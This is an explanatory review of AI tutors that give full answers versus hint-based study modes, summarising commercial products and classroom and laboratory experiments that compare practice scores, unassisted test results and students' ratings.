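# AI tutors that give answers and AI tutors that give hints: user approval and later test scores

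## Answer-giving and hint-based tutors, and how they are judged

An AI tutor is a chat program, built on a large language model, that helps students with schoolwork. For most students, this is a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, which normally gives a full solution when asked. A chatbot used this way is an answer-giving tutor. A hint-based tutor can run on the same model, but its designers have instructed or trained it to hold back the final answer and offer hints, questions or single steps. Hint-based tutors that guide mainly or only by asking questions are called Socratic tutors.

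Chatbots give answers because developers build them to. Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, described the default product as "helpful assistants that can do the work for the user", whereas students need to do the work themselves to learn (Meltzer, 2026, *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes*). Preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward the replies that people prefer, could encourage this too. If students like the tutor that teaches them less, a company that follows its users' approval will build that one. Whether students like it and whether they learn less from it are separate questions, each with its own evidence.

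### One equation, two tutors

Suppose a student is stuck on x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and asks for the answer. An answer-giving tutor replies that the left side factors into (x − 2)(x − 3), that a product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, and that x is therefore 2 or 3. The reply is correct and probably clear, but the student can copy the two numbers without reading the explanation.

The hint-based tutor gets the same message and asks which two numbers multiply to 6 and add up to −5. The student has to list the pairs that multiply to 6 (1 and 6, 2 and 3, and the same pairs with minus signs), find that only −2 and −3 add up to −5, write down the two factors, set each equal to zero and solve. A student who overlooks the minus sign will pick 2 and 3 and get x = −2 and x = −3. A good next hint would be to multiply out (x + 2)(x + 3) and compare the middle term with the original. The whole exchange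 might take five minutes, compared with ten seconds with the other tutor, and some students will give up or open a different chatbot.

After tutoring, a teacher would want to know whether each student solves the next problem of the same kind, such as x² − 7x + 12 = 0, without help. Researchers can score this as next-item correctness.

### How designers make a tutor hold back

The easiest method is a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation and users do not normally see. ChatGPT's study mode began this way. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) published the prompt in *OpenAI*, a blog post from launch day, after asking the chatbot for it in several ways and getting the same text each time. The prompt includes instructions to use "questions, hints, and small steps" and to check understanding after hard parts, along with one line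 in capitals: "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM." Such an instruction is a guardrail, meaning any instruction or design feature that stops a tutor from giving the solution.

Guardrails need not cover everything a student asks. Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025) gives the instructions that Claude generates for a calculus course. They tell the model to ask leading questions and not to solve homework problems directly, but to provide flashcards, outlines and study guides on request, without asking a string of questions first. The model therefore has to decide which kind of request each message is before it replies.

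Instructing a model on how to tutor does not make its mathematics correct. Designers who know the exercises in advance can put the correct solutions in the prompt, where the tutor can use them but the student cannot see them. Without a solution, a model that makes a sign error will give hints that lead to a wrong answer, and the student will have trouble noticing. Storing solutions works for a course with a fixed problem set, but not for a general chatbot, which has to handle any problem a student enters.

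Designers can also limit how much the tutor gives away in a single message, for instance by having it give one step and then wait for a response. They can set this limit in the prompt or in separate software that oversees the tutor. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a "supervisor architecture" for this purpose.

Further training is the most expensive route. Google used it for Gemini's Guided Learning, which at launch ran on LearnLM, a model optimized for education, according to The Decoder's *Guided Learning in Gemini uses questions and explanations to deepen understanding*. Maureen Heymans, a Google vice president, wrote that work with outside education experts had convinced the company that better prompts alone would not be enough, ForkLog reported. OpenAI started with a prompt instead. Its *Introducing study mode* explains that the company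 chose a prompt because it could revise one quickly in response to student feedback, accepted that this would cause "some inconsistent behavior", and planned to train the behavior into its main models later.

### Degrees of withholding

"Hint-based" covers a wide range, and the studies differ in where on the range their tutors sit. The same stuck student might get any of these:

| Degree of withholding | Reply to the student stuck on x² − 5x + 6 = 0 | Work left to the student |
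|---|---|---|
| Questions only | What must be true of two numbers whose product is zero? | Finding the method and carrying it out |
| Brief explanation without the solution | Rewrite the left side as a product of two factors; the product is zero when either factor is | Finding the factors and solving |
| One step at a time | The factors have the form (x − a)(x − b), with a + b = 5 and ab = 6. What are a and b? | The rest of the current step, then the next one |
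| Answer after an attempt | Show me what you tried, and then I'll show you the full solution | An attempt, or something that passes for one |

The tutor in the bottom row is close to an answer-giving tutor for any student willing to type a random guess. A tutor that works one step at a time will also give the entire solution to a student who keeps replying "I don't know", unless its designers have planned for that. A Socratic tutor avoids both problems, but the question in the top row is useless to a student who has never seen factoring. An experiment that finds hints better or worse than answers has therefore tested only one kind of hint.

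In practice, tutors mix these degrees of help, and what makes a good hint also depends on the subject. In an undergraduate pilot of *EduGuard* (2026), a tutor for programming students, a typical hint had the student trace a loop by hand, work out what the code would print, or explain why a condition was not met. Much less is known about what a tutor should do when a hint fails. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports that few studies follow real conversations between students and language models over time, and its authors knew of none that examined whether a tutor with guardrails adapts its help as a student stays stuck.

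The question of when a tutor should give information and when it should withhold it is older than chatbots. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University on software called Cognitive Tutors, named it the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. Giving help saves time, prevents floundering and shows the student a correct solution. Withholding it makes the student practice the step and reveals what the student cannot yet do. A tutor can do too much of either, and Koedinger and Aleven argued that the theory of the time was too imprecise to predict the best balance for a given student and task. As a compromise, their software offered increasingly specific hints on request, the last of which usually gave the step away. Ryan Baker and colleagues reported in 2004 that some students were "gaming the system", for example by clicking through the hints until the answer appeared.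 A student who types "just tell me" to a chatbot is doing much the same thing.

### The commercial study modes

A study mode is a setting that makes a general chatbot act as a hint-based tutor, and the user can switch it off. The three big American chatbots all got one within about four months in 2025.

Claude's learning mode came first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) announced it for universities on April 2, with sample replies such as "How would you approach this problem?" In August, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic expands Claude AI learning mode availability* (2025), Anthropic opened it to all users as an option in a menu of writing styles, and users could turn it off at any time. The learning style is now an optional add-on that users have to find in a directory, install and activate, according to Anthropic's help page *Styles are moving to skills*. Students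 who do not already know about it are unlikely to find it.

ChatGPT's study mode followed on July 29, 2025. From the start, students could turn it on and off during a conversation (Kelly, *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions*). In late 2026 it works on every ChatGPT plan and with every model. It can ask what students already know, explain in layers, quiz them, and work from an uploaded worksheet or a photo of a problem. On a computer, students can leave it by pressing backspace once.

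OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* describes exceptions. An administrator of an eligible university or school workspace can require study mode for ordinary conversations, which removes the switch. Parents can set "study hours" during which a linked teenager's new chats start in study mode, though existing chats don't change. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users under 18 and began placing them in it automatically, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. That version may respond to homework with a reminder that suggests study mode, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, so the hint-based tutor is optional for most teenagers.

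Google added Guided Learning to Gemini on August 6, 2025. The launch post, *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025), showed the same physics problem in both versions. Ordinary Gemini provided the information at once, while Guided Learning began to break the problem into steps. McKay pointed out in *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* that here too students could easily switch back to direct answers.

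Google is now removing much of that choice on school accounts. In November 2026 it announced that Guided Learning would become the default chatbot in Google Classroom, its platform for assigning and collecting schoolwork, where teachers can read their students' chats. *Google will switch off Gemini for school students unless schools opt in* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gemini and Google Search will stay off for school students until an administrator enables each one. It also reports that Google planned to test Guided Learning inside Search at some US schools, where a student who pastes in a physics problem gets prompts to work it out. Students with phones can still ask an ordinary chatbot.

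OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's study mode sometimes gives a direct answer, and suggests that the student ask for hints instead. A college writing teacher who tried it for Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) found it good on specific math questions. When the teacher deliberately gave the wrong exponent while putting 0.000084 into scientific notation, study mode caught the error and guided the teacher to the right one. It did worse with an argument essay. It declined to write the paper, but then supplied a thesis sentence with blanks to fill in, and later rewrote the teacher's opening paragraph as an "example" that a student could paste. This is one person's trial of a product that changes often, but the difference makes sense, because a tutor can help with an equation while holding back the final answer, whereas a sufficiently helpful sample sentence for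 an essay is already part of the assignment.

### Practice scores and unassisted tests

A practice score is how well a student does on exercises while the AI is available, so it measures the student and the tool together. The student who copied x = 2 and x = 3 gets full marks whether or not they understood the explanation, while the student working from a hint may get the exercise wrong. Practice scores therefore give the answer-giving tutor a large advantage that has nothing to do with learning.

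An unassisted test is a later test, taken without AI, to measure learning. In a withdrawal design, researchers give some people AI help, take it away, and then test everyone unaided. In the most useful versions, they randomly assign students to an answer-giving tutor, a hint-based tutor or no AI. Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment of this type in high-school mathematics. According to the summary in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), access to AI improved performance during practice, but students with a relatively unrestricted assistant later did worse on the exam than students who had never had AI.

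The choice of comparison group matters as much as the test. In that experiment, the version with guardrails reduced the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* warns against reading this as a gain over having no AI. A hint-based tutor can beat an answer-giving one and still teach no more than practice from a textbook. A trial that compares a hint-based tutor only with ordinary lessons may show that the tutor works, but not that it works because it withholds answers. OpenAI's own trial of study mode had no answer-giving group.

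Unassisted tests also vary in difficulty. Solving another factorable quadratic ten minutes later is easier than solving unfamiliar problems on an exam a month later, and a tutor's students could do well on one test and poorly on the other.

The standard deviation (SD) measures the usual spread of scores in a group and serves as a common unit for effects. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of a typical group to about the 58th percentile. An intention-to-treat estimate is the effect of being offered a tool. It counts everyone assigned to the tool, whether or not they used it, so an excellent tutor that hardly anyone opens will show an effect close to zero.

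### Ratings, choice and continued use

Approval is any sign that users like a tutor. It can mean the ratings they give when asked, which tutor they choose when offered both, or whether they keep using it.

A student's ratings of tutors and choices between them can easily disagree, even within one week. The same student can sincerely rate the hint-based tutor higher and still choose the one that gives answers. A rating requires no further work and usually comes after the session, when the student can give the tutor credit for effort that was unpleasant at the time. The choice comes before the session, perhaps an hour before an assignment is due.

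Continued use depends on more than whether students like a tutor. A student who has learned to factor quadratics can stop asking about them, whereas one who has been copying solutions needs the tutor again for the next problem set. Heavy use might therefore mean that students love the tutor, or that it has taught them very little. It might also mean that an administrator has made a study mode compulsory, in which case the hours students spend in it reveal little about their preferences. A developer can learn much more from a student who is free to turn the mode off and does so after two messages.

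Students' ratings of a tutor tend to be influenced by perceived learning, which is how much they believe they learned and can differ from what a test shows. A worked solution to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 is easy to follow, and following a solution feels a lot like being able to produce it. Struggling with a hint can feel like failing, even when the struggle is what enables students to solve the next problem. So a student who cares only about learning and answers the survey honestly could still give the higher rating to the tutor that taught less.

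## Classroom experiments that test both designs and then remove the AI

In two experiments, one at a Turkish high school and one in Chinese university courses, researchers gave some students an answer-giving tutor, some a hint-based tutor and some no chatbot, then tested everyone without AI. In both, students who had practiced with the answer-giving tutor scored lower than those who had practiced without a chatbot. Students who had used the hint-based tutor scored about the same as the no-chatbot group in Turkey and higher than that group in China.

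### Four math sessions in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students in the autumn of 2023. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the prompts, regressions and student survey in detail. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's math curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board, then the students worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam with their laptops shut. The groups differed only in the practice period.

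The school had already placed students in classes at random, except for honors classes, which the main analysis leaves out. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions. Some classes practiced with their textbook and notes. Others used GPT Base, a chat window on a laptop running GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The rest used GPT Tutor, which had the same window and model but a much longer prompt. Students could not open other websites, and a teacher and a staff member watched to make sure. The practice problems and the exam both counted toward final grades, so students had good reason to get the practice answers right by any means available. Graduate students from two Turkish universities did the grading so that teachers' expectations of their own students would not affect the scores.

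Every exam problem was similar to a practice problem. In one 11th-grade session, students practiced finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The exam then asked for the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. A student who had understood the practice problem would know to find the slope of the given line first, which here is 1/2. The student would then only have to remember that a perpendicular line has slope −2, which leads to y = −2x. The exam score is therefore close to a measure of next-item correctness. It is a fair test of whether the practice taught anything, but only in the short term, since students took the exam right after practicing.

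The GPT Base prompt told the model to tutor the student through the problem and to "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." A student who typed "what is the answer?" therefore usually got an answer. The GPT Tutor prompt told the model to ask for the student's work before helping, start with as little information as possible, go at most one step beyond what the student had done, and never give the full solution. It also included help unrelated to withholding answers. For each problem, teachers had supplied the correct solution and a list of common mistakes with advice on how to respond. On the parallel-line problem, for example, a student who said the slope was 2 would be warned that the equation was not yet in slope-intercept form. GPT Tutor would also tell students whether an answer they proposed was right.

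### Scores with the AI and without it

The researchers scored all work from 0 to 1 and compared the groups after adjusting for students' grades from the previous year and for session, grader, grade level and teacher. Their estimates are intention-to-treat, so they include the five class sessions that did not use the assigned tool, mostly because of late laptops, software faults or a teacher's mix-up. Leaving those sessions out barely changes the estimates.

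During practice, classes without AI averaged 0.284. GPT Base raised scores by 0.137 (48%), and GPT Tutor raised them by 0.361 (127%). On the exam, classes without AI averaged 0.321. GPT Base students scored 0.054 (17%) lower, and GPT Tutor students scored 0.004 (about 1%) lower.

| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with any AI available | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
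| Exam score, without AI | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| Exam difference from no AI | – | −0.19 SD | −0.01 SD |

Exam scores in the no-AI classes had a standard deviation (SD) of 0.277, so the GPT Base loss is 0.19 SD. A loss of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. The gap between the two tutors, 0.050, is 0.18 SD. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) gives the same figure, though its own trial found that open access to AI raised scores.

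The evidence that GPT Base lowered scores is stronger than the evidence that the loss was 17%. In the preregistered analysis, which compared pairs of groups without the adjustments, GPT Base students scored 0.035 (11%) below the no-AI group. Other versions of the regression, such as those that included honors classes or also controlled for survey answers, gave losses from 0.041 to 0.069. The main estimate has a standard error of 0.022 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.097 to −0.011, which is a loss of 3% to 30%.

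The difference between GPT Tutor and the no-AI group was not significant, but that means little if the estimate is imprecise. The estimate is −0.004 with a standard error of 0.013, so the 95% confidence interval (−0.004 ± 1.96 × 0.013) runs from −0.029 to +0.021. This is equivalent to a range from a 9% loss to a 7% gain relative to the no-AI average, or from −0.11 to +0.08 SD. The experiment is thus good evidence that any harm from GPT Tutor was smaller than the main estimate for GPT Base, but it cannot exclude a loss half that size. It also leaves little room for a benefit, which is striking because GPT Tutor students had just done more than twice as well as the no-AI group on very similar problems.

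The direct comparison of the two tutors matters most for choosing between the designs. In the pre-registered analysis, GPT Tutor students beat GPT Base students on the exam by 0.028, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.052. That is about 0.10 SD, well below the 0.18 SD from the regression. The interval is about as narrow as it would be if all the exam papers were independent of one another, but students in a class share a teacher and a room, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

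Bastani and colleagues found few signs that some students were harmed more than others. GPT Base lowered exam scores by 0.042 for students with below-median grades and by 0.068 for those above the median, but the standard error of the difference was nearly as large as the difference itself. During practice, weaker students gained more from GPT Base than stronger ones did, and both tutors narrowed the spread of scores within classes. On the exam the spread was back to normal, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have wrongly thought that the weaker students were catching up.

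### What students thought they had learned

After each exam, students filled in a short survey about the session. The researchers analyzed most of the answers with a model that treats a five-point rating as a rough measure of an underlying opinion, so the differences from the no-AI classes reported below are approximately in standard deviations of that opinion.

GPT Base students did not notice that they had done worse on the exam. They rated their own exam performance about the same as the no-AI group rated theirs (a difference of −0.02, with a standard error of 0.08). Their ratings of how much they had learned from the whole session were slightly lower (−0.08), but the standard error was also 0.08, so there may have been no difference.

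GPT Tutor students rated their exam performance higher than the no-AI group rated its own (+0.13, standard error 0.06), although their scores were no higher. They also rated the practice session as more useful preparation (+0.27, standard error 0.06). Their ratings of how much they had learned were only slightly higher than the no-AI group's (+0.07, standard error 0.06), a difference that could be due to chance.

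One question measured more directly how much students valued the tools, by asking how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the AI's help during the exam. Compared with the no-AI group, whose members answered about ChatGPT, GPT Base students would give up 2.2 more minutes and GPT Tutor students 3.7 more. This is an odd measure of approval, since wanting help in an exam is not the same as wanting a tutor, and no student had tried both versions. But the answers agree with the ratings in that students who had the hint-based tutor valued it more than the other students valued the answer-giving one.

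In this school, the tutor with the better survey results, GPT Tutor, was also the less harmful one. A developer who relied on the survey would have chosen it over the other tutor, but would also have concluded that it taught more than a textbook, which the exam results don't support. The good ratings most likely came from practice, where GPT Tutor students scored about 65% on graded work that the no-AI group found very hard. Students had good reason to like that help, whether or not it taught them anything.

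### Wrong answers or copied answers

The comparison between the two tutors is seriously confounded because GPT Tutor both withheld solutions and had the correct ones in its prompt. GPT Base had to work out each problem itself, which GPT-4 did badly in 2023. The researchers sent GPT Base the students' most typical request, "what is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems and checked the replies by hand. Only 51% were correct. Another 42% used a wrong method (logical errors), and 8% used the right method but contained a calculation mistake (arithmetic errors).

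The exam loss therefore has two possible explanations. GPT Base may have taught students wrong methods, or students may have used it as what the researchers call a "crutch", copying answers and missing out on the practice. The difference matters for interpreting the effect of answer-giving, because a better model would fix the wrong methods but would not help with copying and could make things worse.

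Bastani and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with the error rates. Some practice problems almost always tripped up GPT-4 and others almost never did. If students had absorbed wrong methods, they should have done particularly badly on exam problems whose practice version GPT-4 tended to get wrong. The researchers estimated how the effect of GPT Base varied with L, the share of replies with logical errors on the matching practice problem, and A, the share with arithmetic errors:

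effect of GPT Base on the exam score = −0.035 − 0.029 × L − 0.099 × A

On the exam, the coefficient on logical errors is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. During practice it was −0.448, so a wrong method reliably lowered students' marks on the problem they were working on but had no detectable effect on their exam marks.

Their other test compares the two types of error during practice. High-school students are fairly good at arithmetic, so if they had read the solutions with any care, they should have caught many of the calculation errors and fewer of the faulty methods. Arithmetic errors should then have lowered their scores less than logic errors did. The two types lowered scores by about the same amount (−0.492 for arithmetic, −0.448 for logic), as one would expect if students copied whatever the AI gave them.

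Both tests favor the crutch explanation, but neither excludes a role for errors. Putting the average error rates into the equation gives −0.035 − 0.029 × 0.42 − 0.099 × 0.08, or about −0.055, which matches the overall loss. Taken at face value, the two error terms contribute −0.020, more than a third of the harm. The remaining −0.035 is the estimated effect on problems that GPT-4 always got right, and with a standard error of 0.027 it could be zero. The estimate for logical errors is also imprecise. Its 95% interval reaches −0.107, and an effect of that size at the average error rate would explain most of the loss. So the lack of evidence that errors mattered doesn't show that they had no effect. The test with arithmetic errors shows that students copied during practice, but not that the copying caused the exam result.

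The same regression also supports the crutch explanation. On practice problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly, the estimated exam effect is −0.035 for GPT Base and +0.029 for GPT Tutor. This gap of 0.064 is at least as large as the gap across all problems. If GPT Tutor's advantage had come mainly from its stored solutions, the gap should have been smaller on problems where GPT Base did not need them. The estimates are noisy, but they suggest that the advantage came mainly from withholding answers or from something else in GPT Tutor's prompt, such as the advice on common mistakes.

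The chat logs are also consistent with this. In the first session, 38% of GPT Base students' opening messages repeated the problem and 29% asked for the answer. By the fourth session, 26% repeated the problem and 36% asked for the answer, so students still mostly wanted the solution. With GPT Tutor, only 6% of opening messages asked for the answer in the first session. By the fourth, the most common opening message was an attempted answer (24%), followed by a request for help in working out how to solve the problem (22%). GPT Tutor students also spent about two minutes longer in the chat per session than GPT Base students, who averaged 15.5 minutes. Without any training, GPT Tutor students worked out what the tool would and would not do and changed how they used it.

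### The same experiment with a model that makes few mistakes

Current chatbots rarely get problems like these wrong. If someone repeated the experiment today, GPT Base would give correct solutions even without the teachers' help, so any exam difference between the tutors would come from how they used the solutions.

A more reliable model would change practice scores the most. On problems that GPT-4 always got right, GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.362, slightly more than GPT Tutor's 0.337. So with a reliable model, the answer-giving tutor should do at least as well as the hint-based one while the AI is available, and GPT Tutor's large lead in practice would disappear. Its lead in the survey might disappear too, if students rated it higher because they were getting better marks. The finding that students valued the less harmful tutor more therefore calls for caution. The GPT Tutor students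 were rating hints backed by correct solutions, while the GPT Base students, in other classes, were rating a tool that got about half the problems wrong.

The effect on the exam loss is harder to predict. When the error terms drop out of the equation, the predicted loss shrinks from 0.054 to about 0.035, but only on the assumption that students would otherwise behave as they did in 2023. Some of the GPT Base students must have learned that the answers were unreliable, and a student who doubts an answer has a reason to work through the problem. With a model that is nearly always right, copying would be a better way to get a good practice grade and students would have little reason to check the answers, so the exam loss could easily grow.

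The researchers argued that people need to keep their skills partly because they have to check the AI's output. That concern is weaker for high-school math, where there is much less left to check. The exam still matters to schools that want their students to be able to solve a quadratic equation without a laptop.

### Guided discovery in university analytics courses

A January 2026 paper by Andy Tao Li, De Liu and Teng Ye reports a field experiment with college students that avoided most of the confound. The main results are in Duke Kunshan University's *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (2026), the abstract of a seminar Li gave there in March. *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the paper, gives more figures, but it gets all three authors' first names wrong, so the figures found only there may be unreliable.

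*The Answer Machine* describes an experiment with 583 students in 12 analytics courses. It covered 7,695 practice problems and 7,831 exam items, or about 13 of each per student. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three tools for a practice session: a search engine based on Bing, a standard ChatGPT chatbot, or a ChatGPT chatbot instructed to use "guided discovery", which gives students enough structure and background to work out the answer themselves. All the students then took a pencil-and-paper exam.

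The guided version had about 200 words of instructions, which directed the model to help students break down the problem, provide essential background knowledge and let students reach the answer themselves, without giving the final answer. Both chatbots used the same GPT-4 model, and the instructions were apparently general, without a stored solution for each problem. If so, both were about equally likely to make mistakes, and the difference between them was in how they helped students.

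Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher than students with the search engine during practice, but 4.18 points lower on the exam. Students with the guided version scored 9.23 points higher on the exam than the search group, and 13.41 points higher than the standard ChatGPT group. The seminar abstract gives the exam differences in percent, while the review gives them in points. Neither reports a standard deviation, so these effects cannot be compared with the Turkish ones on a common scale. The review also reports that the guided version's benefit persisted in another assessment weeks later, but does not give its size at that point. If that holds up, it is an important addition, because the Turkish exams came within minutes of the practice.

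According to Duke Kunshan University's abstract, the loss with standard ChatGPT appeared only on selected-response problems, such as multiple-choice or true/false questions. The loss there was 7.72 points, according to the review. On constructed-response problems, where students write their own answer, standard ChatGPT had a positive effect. The guided version did better than the standard one on both types of problem. The difference between problem types may arise because students can copy a multiple-choice answer as a single letter, whereas students who have to write an answer will read at least some of the explanation and may rephrase it. The Turkish exams do not fit this pattern well, since those students wrote out their work for graders and GPT Base still lowered their scores. Written math may be easier to copy without thinking than written analysis.

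*The Answer Machine* attributes the guided version's success to longer practice, more rounds of conversation and more critical engagement with the replies. Students with the guided version spent 0.49 minutes more on each problem than students with standard ChatGPT, a 49% increase, which implies that the standard group took about one minute per problem. The guided group also had 1.16 more rounds of conversation per problem, and its submitted answers were less similar to the chatbot's wording.

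Practice time explains little of the difference in exam scores. According to the review, each extra minute of practice with the guided version was associated with 4.3 more exam points, while extra minutes with standard ChatGPT were associated with no improvement. At that rate, the half-minute difference in practice time would account for about 2 points of the 13-point gap. These are correlations among students who chose how long to practice, so motivation may explain part of the 4.3 points. But they suggest that telling students to spend longer with an answer-giving tutor would do little to improve their scores.

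Students who already knew more gained more from the guided version. The review reports an additional 6.55 exam points for each unit of familiarity with the course, and larger gains for students with more experience of language models. Most of the sample had substantial experience with them, with an average self-rating of 4.02 out of 5. Better-prepared students would be expected to gain more from a tutor that leaves the last steps to the student, because those who cannot complete the steps alone benefit little. The average gain may therefore not carry over to beginners. In Turkey, by contrast, the researchers found no clear sign that GPT Tutor's effect on the exam depended on students' previous grades.

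### Higher ratings, less use

*The Answer Machine* reports that students in the Chinese experiment rated the guided version higher than standard ChatGPT on information quality, usefulness and value for learning, but used the standard version 12.9% more. The review presents this as a choice "between a tool that challenges and a tool that accommodates", with students choosing the second. If that were right, students would have favoured one tutor in a survey and the other in practice.

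According to Duke Kunshan University's abstract, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the tools, so students could not choose between standard ChatGPT and the guided version. They could only choose whether to use the chatbot they were assigned. The 12.9% is almost certainly a difference between groups, meaning that students with standard ChatGPT used it more than students with the guided version used theirs.

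A student's decision not to use an available tutor is still some evidence of how much the help seems worth at that moment, and hints were apparently worth a little less than answers. The difference is small, though, and its direction depends on how usage is measured. The guided group used its chatbot less overall but exchanged more messages per problem and spent longer on each one, so its usage might well have been higher if measured in minutes or messages. Usage would also be lower if students tried problems alone first and asked for help only when stuck, which most teachers would welcome.

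The ratings are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If each student used only one chatbot, the higher scores for the guided version and the lower scores for the standard one came from different people, and no student could compare the two from experience. According to the seminar abstract, however, students recognized the guided version's advantages while relying more heavily on the standard one, and they overestimated how much standard ChatGPT helped them learn. In an example from the review, students with standard ChatGPT gave higher ratings for "germane load", the mental effort that goes into learning, than students who had to find the answers themselves. In Turkey, GPT Base students also failed to notice that they had learned less. The two experiments support each other well on this point, which is a problem for any developer who relies on students to report which tutor is teaching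 them.

### Why hints only restored scores in one place and raised them in the other

Open help lowered later scores in both experiments, in two countries, with teenagers and with college students. The results for hint-based tutors differ more, and chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference. On a scale from 0 to 100, the upper end of GPT Tutor's confidence interval is a gain of about 2 points, well below the 9 points that the review reports for the guided version.

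The students without a chatbot had different kinds of help in the two countries. In Turkey, they had just watched a teacher solve examples, and they practiced with the course textbook and their own notes. That is a good way to prepare for an exam on the same topic, so a hint-based tutor has to be very good to improve on it. In China, they had a search engine, which they seem to have used little. Students with ChatGPT were 3.8 times more likely to use their tool than students with the search engine. Many in the search group probably worked without help and may not have solved the problems they got stuck on.

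Time may have mattered as well. The Turkish practice period was part of a 90-minute lesson, so a student who spent five minutes on hints for one problem had five minutes less for the others. The college students could apparently spend longer on a problem, and they did so with the guided version. Some of their gain could have come from studying more, although the review's figures suggest that most of it did not.

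The prompts also differed in ways beyond withholding the answer. The guided version supplied background knowledge and helped to break the problem down from the start. GPT Tutor asked for the student's work first and then gave as little help as it could, but it did tell students whether a proposed answer was right, so a student could try one number after another. The prompt had the model ask for an explanation when a student gave a correct answer without guidance, but by then the student could already write the answer down for the practice grade and move on. Attempted answers made up about a quarter of opening messages in both the first and the last session. Many of these were surely honest attempts. Still, a tutor that checks answers on request can raise practice scores a great deal without teaching the method, which is the pattern GPT Tutor produced.

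## Laboratory and online experiments on open and restricted help

Controlled experiments outside the Turkish and Chinese classrooms have had mixed results on whether open access to AI lowers later scores. In two, university students with unrestricted AI access did better on unassisted tests, but in a series of online experiments, adults with the same access did worse. Some trials comparing Socratic tutors with direct answers have favored the tutors, and others have favored direct answers.

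### Reading a textbook with a chatbot beside it

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) predicted that students would learn more from an AI tutor if they had to read on their own first. In February 2025, they gave 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory 25 minutes to study seven pages of an introductory economics textbook. One group had only the text. A second group also had a GPT-4 chatbot beside it on the screen, which drew on the course material. A third group read alone for ten minutes and then had the same chatbot for the remaining 15. Nobody could take notes. Supervisors then closed every window on the students' screens, and the students took a 25-question multiple-choice test that paid €0.25 for each correct answer.

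The prediction was wrong. Access to the chatbot, immediate or delayed, raised scores by 0.23 SD on average. Students who had it throughout scored 0.34 SD above the text-only group. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 SD above it, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's abstract describes the difference between the two chatbot groups as significant, but the p-value is 0.066, and the reported figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.42 SD. These results are good evidence that the delay didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

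Students with immediate access to the chatbot still did the reading themselves. They read for an average of 5.7 minutes before their first message, then asked more as they went along. Those who had to wait read for 11.2 minutes, then sent many longer messages at first and fewer later. Fischer and colleagues suspect that these students had accumulated questions during the enforced reading. That is plausible, but they also had ten fewer minutes with a tool that seems to have been useful.

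The Berlin experiment delayed access to the chatbot for one group but did not withhold answers from either. Both groups used the same chatbot, which answered whatever they asked, so neither had a hint-based tutor. Students in Berlin had to understand seven pages, and one who had a hard paragraph explained still had most of that work to do, whereas students in Turkey could skip the work of solving practice problems by getting solutions from GPT Base. The Berlin experiment is a reason to doubt "read first, ask later" rules and the idea that easy access to AI is always bad for learning. It has little bearing on whether a tutor should give away the answer to an exercise.

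The students' opinions would have misled a developer into making users wait for the AI. Students who had to wait enjoyed preparing for the test more than the text-only group did (0.31 SD), while the increase for those with immediate access was smaller and could be due to chance (0.20 SD). Both groups were about equally confident of their scores. When asked how long someone should read before turning to the AI, students recommended about 15.5 minutes, nearly three times as long as the best-scoring group had waited.

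### Learning facts and writing an essay

Contractor and Reyes used a task closer to an ordinary college assignment. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. For one essay, students had to say which of three barriers to carbon capture was the most important to overcome first. Everyone had a short introductory reading and could search the web. Roughly half could also use any AI they liked, and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen. All students then answered five multiple-choice questions unaided. About a week later they returned to answer ten new questions and write a new essay, again without AI.

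Students with AI access scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Both gains equal 0.27 SD, because scores were less spread out on the second, longer test. The 95% intervals run from roughly 0.02 to 0.5 SD, so the true benefit could be quite small. These are intention-to-treat estimates, so they include the students with access who never used the account, about a third of the group. Students with AI access were also 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules, and Contractor and Reyes estimated that this cheating could explain up to a third of their advantage on the first test.

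The difference from the Turkish result makes sense given what students had to learn. Students answer a multiple-choice question about CRISPR by remembering what they have read or been told, and a chatbot's explanation gives them another chance to read it. Finding the slope of a perpendicular line is a procedure, which students learn largely by doing it themselves.

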